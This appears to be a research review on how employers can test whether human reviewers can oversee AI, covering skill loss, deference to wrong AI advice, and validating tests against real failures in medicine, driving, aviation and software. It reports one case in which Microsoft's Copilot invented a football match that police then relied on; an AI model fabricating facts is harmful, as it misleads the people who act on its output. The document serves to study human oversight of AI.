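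Self-reports can be accurate for a group. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers with AI reported learning less than those without it, and they had learned less. Surveys might therefore suggest which departments to test first. But an employer needs to know which reviewers can work unaided, and many members of a group can be wrong about themselves even when the group is right on average. Lenharo cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. This shows that the concern is widespread, but not whether the physicians have lost skills.

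### The studies compared

| Study | Design | Measure | Result | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before and after, 19 experienced endoscopists, no comparison group | Adenoma detection on AI-free days | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | That unaided detection fell, but not whether skill, effort or patients changed |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Before, during and after AI, 13 endoscopists | Detection of polyps of 5 mm or more | No significant change after AI | That a large lasting loss is unlikely, but not a small or brief one |
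| Okumura and colleagues | Three years at one centre, matched patients | Adenoma detection without AI | No decline, and gains among strong detectors | That long use need not lower unaided detection |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | Past records of six endoscopists | Quality of later colonoscopies | Better after training with AI | That a benefit is possible |
| Casner and colleagues | Simulator, 16 airline pilots | Hand control and the thinking behind manual flight | More problems with the thinking | Which skills are weak, but not whether they declined |
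| Ebbatson and colleagues | Simulator, airline pilots compared at one time | Manual handling | Related to recent flying | That recent practice goes with skill |
| Haslbeck and Hoermann | Simulator, 126 airline pilots compared at one time | Manual landing approach | Recent practice predicted more than total experience | That long experience doesn't guarantee current skill |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | Case study after a system's removal | Ability to do routine accounting tasks | Accountants had forgotten several | That skills can be lost after a decade of disuse |
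| Shen and Tamkin | Randomised, 52 programmers | Quiz without AI on a new library | About 50% with AI, 67% without | That AI can reduce what people learn in one session |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues | Randomised, 585 people in the larger fractions experiment | Three fraction problems without AI | 71% after AI, 77% without | An immediate drop in performance, but not lasting loss |
| Hümmer and colleagues | Three surveys, 21 to 36 people, no comparison group | Confidence, and accuracy with ChatGPT allowed | Less confidence in proving answers | How people felt, but not what they could do unaided |

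## Whether unaided ability predicts catching errors when the AI is present

Any loss of unaided skill from long use of AI affects reviewers' normal work only if that skill helps them catch errors while the AI is running. An expert who would have spotted a fault working alone may miss it because the AI approved the work, while a less skilled colleague who opens every file may catch it.

A reviewer who finds more faults alone can catch fewer when the AI is present. Suppose an AI has approved some faulty work, and its approval never helps a reviewer find a fault. An expert who would find 90% of the faults alone, but would flag only half of those after seeing the approval, catches 45%. A colleague who would find 60% alone, and would still flag 90% of those, catches 54%. A test with the AI off measures how many faults each reviewer finds alone, but not how many of those they would still flag after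 seeing the AI's approval.

### Scores with and without the checker

Gan and Gan propose testing the same people with and without an automated checker, and scoring the checker alone on the same cases. In their example, people have a d' of 1.645 alone and 2.993 with the checker. If the two sources of evidence are independent and fully used, the checker contributes

$$2.993^2 - 1.645^2 = 8.96 - 2.71 = 6.25$$

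The checker's own d' should therefore be 2.5, the square root of 6.25. The examiner can compare this prediction with the checker's actual score.

Suppose the checker does score 2.5 alone, but people using it score only 2.6. The square of 2.6 is 6.76, which is 2.20 less than the predicted 8.96. Either overlap or deference could explain the shortfall, and its size isn't enough to tell which. People who copied the checker's every verdict would score 2.5 and fall short by 2.71, which is all they could have contributed themselves.

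Overlap between a person's information and the AI's can also mislead the person. In an interview with MIT IDE, the researcher Alex Moehring says that people fail to account for this correlation. For example, a radiologist and an AI may both misread the same shadow on a scan, and the radiologist may wrongly take their agreement as confirmation.

If a checker reports only "pass" or "fail", even people who use it perfectly will fall somewhat short of what the additive formula predicts. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) calculates that a person and such an aid, each with a d' of 1, can reach at most about 1.3 together, while the formula predicts 1.41. If the aid's d' is 2 and the person's is 1, the limit is about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing.

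People with the checker might instead score 3.3, or 10.89 when squared. This excess suggests that the people and the tool complement each other. For instance, a checker might flag an odd line without identifying what is wrong with it, and an expert might then find a fault that neither would have found alone. Gan and Gan also suggest testing whether the tool adds more for people with a higher unaided d'. If it adds 3 to a weak reviewer's squared score and 6 to a strong reviewer's, unaided skill is helping people use the tool.

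The method needs large tests. If each of the three scores came from a different set of 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the shortfall would have a standard error of about 2, so an examiner could easily miss even complete deference. Scoring the checker on the same cases that people judged with its help removes much of this error, because someone who copies the checker gets the same cases right and wrong.

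An examiner should also report results separately for faults that the checker misses, as the nurse study did for misleading advice. A checker with a d' of 2.5 and a 5% false-alarm rate misses about 20 of every 100 faults, and the test must include enough missed faults to estimate what share people catch.

### People who ignore good advice

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) tested the additive prediction directly. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images of random dots contained more blue or more orange, both alone and with an automated aid that was right 93% of the time (a d' of 3). The aid raised their d' by about 0.5, but they still scored about 1.0 below the additive prediction. On average, they would have done better if the more accurate of the two, usually the aid, had made every decision.

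The experiments rule out two explanations for the shortfall. Bartlett and McCarley generated the aid's judgements at random around the right answer, without analysing the image, so the same dots can't have misled both the person and the aid. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave the strength of its evidence as a number, but people did no better with the number than without it, so the shortfall didn't arise because the aid gave only a verdict. People gave the aid's answer less weight than the ideal strategy required, so ignoring good advice can produce a shortfall as well as accepting bad advice.

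The problem also occurs in face matching. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people with a face recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) found that people made nearly ideal use of an aid that was barely better than chance, and much poorer use of a reliable one. An employer therefore can't assume that reviewers who worked well with last year's AI will work equally well with a better one.

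### Doctors who see a wrong answer

The clearest evidence on *u* and *k* comes from medicine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. For each question, the physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and the sources it cited, and then could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts make it possible to separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong:

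| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 (99%) |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 (64%) |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

When the AI was wrong, physicians had first answered correctly on their own in 48 of 92 decisions (*u* = 52%). They kept that answer in 31 of the 48 (*k* = 65%). No physician who started with a wrong answer found the right one after seeing wrong advice, so physicians' final answers were right in only 34% of the 92 decisions. On these questions, physicians had to know the answer beforehand to catch the AI's error, but they often abandoned it after seeing the wrong advice.

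The cited sources seem to have strongly affected whether physicians kept their right answers. Physicians who thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer kept their own in 8 of 23 cases, while those who saw no support kept theirs in 23 of 25. No source can really have supported a wrong answer, but a passage about the relevant disease or drug can look like proof. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more readily convinced by the sources.

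*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
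|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test using only those cases would have missed the difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still got most cases wrong. The figures don't show how well any of them would have done alone, so years of experience serve here as a proxy for unaided skill. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* likewise found that trainees and fully trained clinicians responded differently to right and wrong suggestions. Overall, its participants were right 62.5% of the time with a right suggestion and 40.0% with a wrong one.

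Doctors who know about AI's weaknesses can still be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The half who received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial didn't measure unaided performance, so it can't show whether the physicians who diagnose best on their own were misled least. It also can't show whether the course helped, because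 everyone took it.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same research group (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tried to help physicians decide when to be suspicious of ChatGPT. They again planted errors in three of six cases, this time for 72 physicians. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights may have prompted physicians to use skills they already had. But the lights also gave them new evidence about which recommendations were wrong, so even a physician with little skill could have benefited.

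People with weak unaided skill can gain more from AI on average and still be poor at overseeing it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. Those who had done worst alone improved most, though some of that is probably regression to the mean. After using AI, 65 students were more accurate and 26 were less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. This suggests that students noticed when the AI had changed their minds but not whether the change had made them more accurate.

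### Programmers who oversee a coding agent

The 36 people in *Looks Fine to Me* each used an AI agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two failed the supplied checks, and two passed them despite a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects, with beginners fixing 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The correlation was 0.34 (p = 0.041), but with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.6. The skill groups were also based on self-ratings, not on a test without the agent. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect, so using agents often does not seem to make up for weaker Python.

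The study traced where each attempt to catch a hidden defect failed. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the supplied checks. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 this produced evidence of the defect. They recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. (The other two repairs came about in other ways.) The largest drop, from 65 tasks to 40, was therefore where participants made extra checks but did not examine a risk specific to the task.

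One function had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. This check takes very little Python, so the programmer mainly has to think about what could go wrong with a bill. That is closer to problem framing, which an unaided coding test might leave out.

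Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of that difference is time spent repairing the defect after finding it, so it is only limited evidence that effort helps people find defects. Extra activity alone was not enough to find them. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their repair rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. About the same share did extra checks in both rounds, but they recognised defects more often in the second. Their knowledge of Python is unlikely to have changed that much between rounds. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap, so part of the improvement may have come from suspicion and part from practice.

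Suspicion may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, the same reviewer could be a good safeguard on one task and a poor one two tasks later, with no change in skill.

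### Experienced recruiters and better AI

An earlier experiment found that experience can help or hurt, depending on how good the AI is. For the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from test scores. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, the recruiters worked either with an AI that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, or with no AI. They knew which one they had.

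Recruiters with the 75% AI judged applicants more accurately than those with the 85% AI. They also spent more time on each application and were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which careful checking always gives the right answer but takes effort. In a simplified version, a right decision is worth 1 and the effort of checking subtracts 0.2. A recruiter who checks then gets 0.8, which is better than following an AI that is right 75% of the time but worse than following one that is right 85% of the time. So if two recruiters are equally skilled, the one with the worse AI checks everything and makes no mistakes, while the one with the better AI checks nothing and gets 15% of decisions wrong.

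The results came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. They improved on the low-quality AI's advice, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. According to Dell'Acqua, they were more likely to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it is almost always right. This could mean they were more willing to disagree with the AI but no better at telling when they should. The radiologists' results allow the same interpretation, since a radiologist who paid little attention to the suggestions would also have resisted the wrong ones. To find out whether experts can tell when to disagree, an examiner also has to count how often they reject correct advice.

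### Asking for a judgement first

Overseers who must record their own answer before seeing the AI's can't simply copy it. This might make their unaided skill a better predictor of whether they catch the AI's errors, but the evidence so far is limited.

All the physicians in the skin disease study answered before seeing the AI's answer, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted. They might have given up more if they had seen the AI's answer from the start, but Chanda and colleagues had no comparison group that did.

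*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. In both orders, doctors made better diagnoses with the AI than with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. Average scores like these don't show which order helps when the AI is wrong. Bartlett and McCarley also cite a 2006 study in which people depended on an automated aid to a similar degree whether they saw its advice before or after the material they were judging.

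Prompts that make people question the advice have worked better. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. People tended to find the most effective prompts the most frustrating. Ghosh and colleagues found that asking people both to identify a plan's assumptions and to consider what-if questions worked no better than asking about the assumptions alone.

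A trial could settle this question by first testing reviewers without AI and then giving them new cases, some with wrong advice. Half the reviewers, chosen at random, would answer before seeing the advice. If answering first makes skill matter more, the unaided scores should be better predictors of who catches the wrong advice in that half than in the other. The trial would also have to measure time, because answering first could use up most of the time that the AI saves. An employer could limit the extra time by asking for first answers on a random sample of cases, which would also give reviewers some practice and show how often they abandon a right answer.

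### How much unaided skill matters in different tasks

In diagnosis and other work where the reviewer has to know the answer, unaided skill seems necessary but not sufficient. The best evidence that it is necessary is the 44 decisions in which both physician and AI started out wrong. The 17 right answers that physicians abandoned show that it isn't sufficient. But this evidence is about knowledge of the particular case, which a doctor with a high overall score may still lack.

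Unaided skill matters less in programming, because a reviewer can run the code. A beginner who thinks of testing a refund can expose a fault that an expert has missed. But the reviewer still has to think of the test and understand the result, and in five tasks participants produced evidence of the defect without realising what it meant. A reviewer needs almost no skill when a simple check is conclusive, such as multiplying proposed factors to see if they give the original number, but must still be willing to do the check.

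When the AI is much more accurate than people, as in the dot experiments, people's average performance depends mostly on how well they use its advice. A reviewer with little skill can score well by following the AI but will miss whatever it misses. Unaided skill would add little to that reviewer's average, but it is still needed to catch the AI's mistakes unless a second tool can catch them.

A test with the AI off is therefore better at identifying people who can't oversee a task than at certifying those who can. Riedl and Weidmann found a moderate link between people's ability alone and their ability with AI, which suggests that the test will also misjudge many people in between. An employer could follow it with a second test in which the AI gives wrong advice on some cases and right advice on others. A reviewer who passes the first test but fails the second probably needs practice in disagreeing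 with the AI, or more time to check its advice, rather than another course in the subject.

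## Whether the tests can be validated against real oversight failures

The physicians who gave up right answers after seeing an AI's wrong one were answering researchers' questions in an experiment. But an employer needs to know whether reviewers who score well on a test let fewer serious faults through at work. Nobody appears to have published an answer for any test of AI overseers. Researchers have studied the same question for drivers and radiologists, and the links they found between test scores and real-world performance are mostly real but weak.

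### From a score to a decision

According to Peh and colleagues, psychologists once called a test valid if its scores predicted something, but now they call a particular interpretation and use of the scores valid. A quiz on payment code might be valid for choosing who needs training but not for deciding who may approve releases alone.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validation as an argument with four steps. Suppose a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted double-payment faults, and the employer wants to let the reviewer approve payment changes alone.

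1. **From performance to score.** The score of 75% has to reflect what the reviewer did. It doesn't if two of the "faults" were harmless or a colleague gave away the answers.
2. **From the score to similar tasks.** With another 20 double-payment faults, the same reviewer might have caught only 11.
3. **From similar tasks to real work.** Real faults are rarer and less tidy, and some arrive late on a Friday.
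4. **From real work to a decision.** Even if the reviewer would catch 75% of real faults, the employer has to decide whether that is enough, or whether a second reviewer would be worth the cost.

*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical educators, lists typical evidence for these steps, such as rater training for the first, the number of cases for the second and a realistic setting for the third. Strong evidence at one step can't replace missing evidence at another.

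| Test | Score | Similar tasks | Real work | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with the AI off | Sound where cases have known answers | Can be calculated, but nobody has done so for AI overseers | Experiments with wrong advice, but no link to real failures | No tested pass mark |
| Problem framing and alternatives | Raters can agree on creative tasks | Probably needs many cases | None | None |
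| Planted errors | Strong, because the examiner knows each fault | Weak for kinds of fault not planted | The setting is real, but no comparison with real missed faults | Minimum scores exist for airport screeners |
| Person, tools and organisation together | Good if right and wrong advice are scored separately | May change with each AI version | Some realistic settings, but no link to real failures | None |

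The third step is the weakest for all four tests. Peh and colleagues acknowledge this about their own commercial test. Only its scoring and the placement of its pass mark have any support so far, all of it from simulations. The argument that the test reflects real work relies on its tasks coming from descriptions of real jobs. They want to compare scores with supervisors' judgements next, which would help, although supervisors don't know about faults that a reviewer missed and nobody else found.

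### How many failures it takes

The obvious way to test the third step is to wait and see who lets serious faults through. Suppose an employer divides its reviewers into two equal groups by test score, and the low scorers let serious faults through at twice the rate of the high scorers. If the test were worthless, each recorded failure would have a 1 in 2 chance of coming from the low scorers. With a doubled rate, the chance is 2 in 3. The employer therefore has to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads two times in three. To have an 80% chance of doing so at the 5% significance level, the number of failures needed is

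$$n \approx \left[\frac{1.96\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12} + 0.84\sqrt{\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13}}{\tfrac23-\tfrac12}\right]^2 \approx 68$$

This formula treats the count as continuous, but failures come in whole numbers. Correcting for that raises the number of failures needed to about 73. If reviewers let through an average of one serious fault per 10,000 decisions, the employer needs records of about 730,000 decisions.

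A reviewer who handles 50 changes a day makes about 11,000 decisions a year. Ten reviewers would need more than six years, by which time the AI and many of the staff would have changed. A company with 1,000 reviewers would need three weeks. The rarity of failures is therefore a severe obstacle for a hospital department, but perhaps not for the largest software companies or for several employers who pool their records.

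But the doubled rate is an optimistic assumption. If low scorers fail only 25% more often, the employer needs about 650 failures, or 6.5 million decisions.

### Why the records mislead

Even a company with millions of decisions can count only the failures that somebody finds. If it eventually discovers a third of them, it needs three times as many decisions as it would if it found them all. Teams may also differ in the share they discover, so a team that misses 40 faults and later learns of 20 has the same record as one that misses 20 and learns of them all.

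Managers often give the hardest work to their best people, so ranking reviewers by the faults they let through can put the best below weaker colleagues. Suppose an expert catches 90% of faults and gets difficult changes, of which 2% are faulty. The expert lets 2 faults through per 1,000 changes. A weaker colleague catches 70% but gets simple changes, of which 0.5% are faulty, and so lets through 1.5 per 1,000. An employer could avoid this by assigning a share of the changes at random.

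Hindsight distorts how investigators judge each case. An investigator who knows that customers paid twice will find the faulty line obvious, although it may have looked ordinary among 300 others. People who don't know the outcome, and who see the case mixed with uneventful ones, would judge more fairly whether a competent reviewer should have caught the faulty line.

When overseers fail because they lack time or authority, test scores appear less closely linked to failures, even if the test measures ability perfectly. Road-safety researchers have a similar problem, since a driver with excellent reactions can still be hit from behind.

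Acting on test scores also makes the test harder to validate. If the employer retrains or removes everyone who fails, nobody finds out how they would have done as overseers. The best time to collect validation data is therefore before the scores have consequences.

### Hazard tests and crashes

In a hazard-perception test, a learner driver watches video clips filmed from the driver's seat and responds as soon as a hazard starts to develop. The British test gives up to five points per hazard, with more for earlier responses. The skill resembles an overseer's because the driver must notice trouble in a mostly ordinary scene while there is still time to act. Britain and several Australian states require a hazard-perception test for a licence.

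*Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (Boufous, Ivers and colleagues, 2011) followed 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales and linked their test attempts to police crash reports. Drivers who failed the test at least twice before passing were 1.83 times as likely to crash as those who passed first time (95% interval 1.27 to 2.63). In a 2026 review, Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, considers this the best available estimate because both the test results and the crashes came from official records.

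The extra risk appeared only among men who needed three or more attempts, whose risk was 2.5 times as high. Women who needed that many attempts had no extra risk. Austroads also suggests that repeated failure may partly reflect poor English or a willingness to take risks. A test can predict failures for reasons other than the skill it is supposed to measure.

Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, found a weaker link in Queensland. Drivers who failed the test were 25% more likely to crash in the following year, not counting parking and reversing (95% interval 6% to 48%). The researchers chose the pass mark that best separated drivers who crashed from those who didn't in their own data, so it would probably work somewhat less well for other drivers. But the drivers reported their own scores and crashes,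 and errors in those reports could have made the link look weaker than it is.

Two other studies in the Austroads review are less encouraging. In a large British survey by Wells and colleagues, drivers with the best scores reported only 4.5% fewer relevant crashes than those who barely passed. An American study by Thomas and colleagues found no correlation between test scores and police-reported crashes.

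Even the strongest of these results predicts little about an individual. If 4% of drivers who pass the first time crash within a year, and the risk is 1.83 times as high for drivers who failed repeatedly, about 7% of that second group would crash and 93% would not. A licensing authority can reasonably use such a result to decide who needs more practice, but an employer that dismissed reviewers on similar evidence would mostly dismiss people who would never have caused a serious failure.

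Even if hazard-perception scores predict crashes, training that raises the scores may not prevent crashes. In the American study, training improved scores without reducing crashes overall. *Driver2020* (Helman and Weekley, 2024) reports a randomised British trial in which offering learners hazard-perception training did not reduce the collisions they reported in their first year. The trial mainly measured the effect of offering the training rather than of using it, because only 3% to 16% of the people offered its various programmes used them. Learners who used the hazard training reported fewer attempts at the theory test and less speeding soon after they qualified. If coaching reviewers likewise raised their scores without reducing the faults that reach customers, the scores would predict those faults less well than before.

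### Test sets and missed cancers

Breast-screening programmes in England and Australia regularly give test sets to the people who read mammograms. A set typically has 60 cases, about a third with cancer. In England, two people read each real mammogram, so the programme has a record of the cancers that the first reader missed and the second found.

*The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2021) compared cancers missed in a test set with cancers missed in real life for 536 mammogram readers over three years. Readers who missed more cancers in the test also missed more at work, with a correlation of 0.228. The link is very unlikely to be chance, but test results accounted for only about 5% of the variation in real misses, so the study's conclusion that the test "accurately reflects" real performance is too strong.

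The true link is probably closer than 0.228, because both measures are noisy. A reader who sees 4,500 women as first reader in three years will meet about 36 cancers, at a typical rate of eight per 1,000 women. If the reader misses four of them, one more piece of bad luck would raise the miss rate by a quarter. Noise weakens a correlation as follows:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of test} \times \text{reliability of work record}}$$

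If half of the variation in each measure reflected lasting differences between readers, the true correlation would be 0.228/0.5, or about 0.46. The test would then be a useful, though far from precise, guide to who is good at the job.

Very low test scores also seem to be linked to finding fewer cancers at work. In the English programme, readers who scored far below the rest found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in their real screening work, compared with 7.9 for the others. The programme could justify checking on these readers, but the difference is less than one cancer per 1,000 women.

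*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher correlation with a different outcome. The outcome was the change in 41 Australian readers' real cancer detection between the two years before their first test set and the two years after it. The share of cancers a reader caught in the test correlated with that change at 0.688.

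But this seems to mostly reflect how readily readers flagged a case. The 28 readers whose detection improved had caught a median of 92.5% of the test's cancers and correctly cleared 66.5% of the healthy cases. The other 13 had caught 85% and cleared 83%. These figures give a d', the measure of how well someone tells faulty items from sound ones, of about 1.87 for the improvers and 1.99 for the others, so the improvers were no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Their criterion was much lower (−0.51 against −0.04), meaning they flagged cases more readily. The study's own measures of overall discrimination were almost unrelated to the change in detection.

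The improvers had also started with lower detection rates, at 52.7 cancers per 10,000 women compared with 61.8, so part of their gain may be regression to the mean. The analysis left out how many healthy women each reader called back. An employer who validated a test only against missed faults could make the same mistake and reward reviewers who reject a lot of sound code.

### What AI oversight lacks

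These studies were possible because thousands of people did nearly the same task, took a common test, and worked where someone recorded the outcomes. A biopsy eventually shows whether a suspicious shadow was cancer, and police record crashes regardless of how the driver did on a test. Crashes and cancers are also common enough that a few years of records include many of them.

AI oversight has few of these advantages. Reviewers check code at one company and loan decisions at another, and they share no common test. Employers rarely have reason to publish their failures. The work also changes whenever a new model makes different mistakes. Driving examiners can change their clips without repeating the crash studies, so TRL's *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* checked new computer-generated clips against driving experience. An equivalent check for code reviewers would compare senior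 reviewers with junior ones, but seniority is a poor guide to whether someone can still work unaided.

However, an employer could copy breast screening's use of a second reader. If another reviewer independently checked a random 5% of approved changes, without knowing who had approved them, the company would learn how many faults each original reviewer had missed that the second one caught. Faults that both missed would remain unknown, as they do in screening.

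### Three failures in detail

Statistics from other fields can't show which of the proposed tests would have detected a particular problem. Accident reports can give some idea, but an investigator who already knows the outcome will always find a test that seems to fit.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had spent much of the trip looking at a phone and looked back at the road about a second before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

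A test with the automation off would have given no warning, because the operator would have had to drive and nothing suggests that she couldn't. A hazard-perception test would have given no warning either, since people watch the screen when they know they are being tested. An unannounced planted event, such as a signal at random moments that the operator had to acknowledge, might well have exposed her inattention.

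But the company didn't need a new test, because it already had cameras in the car. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, its managers rarely checked the recordings. The company had also reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. The Board primarily blamed the operator's distraction, and listed the company's poor supervision of its operators among the contributing causes. Anyone assessing the whole arrangement, as supporters of joint testing recommend, would have asked whether managers were reviewing the recordings.

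In the **Air France 447** crash, the overseers were pilots and the automation was an ordinary autopilot. Over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

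The French investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in 2012 that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings. A test without automation is the natural way to find such a gap, but a routine manual landing wouldn't have found it. The test would have needed a simulator at cruising altitude and false speed readings that the pilots weren't expecting. Working out which problem they had mattered as much as flying the plane, because the crew had to do that first. If several crews had failed such a test, the airline would have learned that its training was at fault, which is more useful than a ranking of its pilots.

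**West Midlands Police, 2025.** Police in England's West Midlands supported a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at the club's football match against Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. The intelligence behind the decision mentioned an earlier match that had never taken place. The chief constable repeatedly told Parliament that the force had not used AI, but later admitted that Microsoft's Copilot had invented the match, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports.

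HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, reviewed recordings and papers from six planning meetings, according to its letter to the Home Secretary. Its preliminary review found that confirmation bias had influenced the force's recommendation, according to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. The Home Secretary quoted the chief inspector's criticism of the force for "not paying enough attention to important matters of detail", including at senior levels, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026).

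Checking whether a football match took place requires no special skill, so a test of analytical ability would probably have missed the problem. Planting a false claim in an intelligence file might have revealed it, particularly if the claim supported what the officers already believed. Planting only surprising errors would make the reviewers look more careful than they are. The force's leader was also telling Parliament that it had not used AI, so the force was unlikely to be testing the people who checked the AI's work. Any programme of tests therefore has to start with a list of where AI output enters decisions.

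In all three cases, the test that might have helped depended on details that are easy to see only afterwards. The reports also don't show how many false alarms the tests would have raised by failing attentive operators, competent crews and careful officers.

### Introducing a tool in random order

Gan and Gan propose a study that would be better than looking back at accidents. Teams that do the same recurring task would all receive an AI checker, but in random order. Researchers would test everyone before any team gets the checker, and repeatedly afterward with the checker removed. Medical researchers call this design a *stepped wedge*.

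Suppose ten teams get the checker in January, ten in April, ten in July and ten in October. In September, the April teams have used it for five months and the October teams still work without it. If the April teams do worse than the October teams on an unaided test that month, the difference can't be due to a hard test or a busy summer, because both groups had the same test and summer. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison.

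The researchers would also record how much unaided work and training each person did, because Gan and Gan predict a loss of skill only where the checker reduces practice enough to matter. Separately assigning training at random could show whether replacing the lost practice prevents the decline. If ability stayed the same when practice fell, Gan and Gan's assumption that skill fades would be wrong for that task.

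The study would have to be fairly large or fairly long. With the example's figures, a standard error of 0.8 and a loss of 0.37 in squared d' per period, comparing two groups after one period would take about 75 people in each. After four periods without practice, the loss would be about 1.2, and eight people in each group might be enough. Real differences between people and teams would raise both group sizes. A longer study also risks losing its comparison group, which disappears once the last teams have the checker.

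Such a study could show that introducing the tool lowered unaided scores, but it would not by itself show that low scores lead to failures, because its outcome is another test score. In Gan and Gan's model, staff with a better checker lose skill but still catch more errors as long as the checker works, so a company could see unaided scores and serious failures fall together. Waiting for real outages wouldn't show whether low scores lead to failures either, because the change that breaks the checker may also make the work harder.

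The study would come closer to real failures if, on randomly chosen days, the company hid the checker's verdicts from reviewers, kept the checker running in the background, and released nothing until both had finished. The company could then see which faults the checker caught and the reviewers missed in real work, and keep those faults from reaching customers. If the earlier test scores predicted those misses, that would be direct evidence for the third step of the validity argument, but only for work done without the checker.

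### Near misses and errors found later

Researchers can also use a more common kind of failure in place of serious ones. Suppose colleagues find an ordinary bug in one of every 200 approved changes. Collecting 73 of these takes 14,600 decisions, or about six weeks' work for ten reviewers, instead of 730,000. The cancers that a second reader finds are a particularly good substitute, because a missed cancer is the failure that screening exists to prevent. Ordinary bugs can be a weaker one, because a misspelt label that a code reviewer misses is much less similar to a leak of customers' data.

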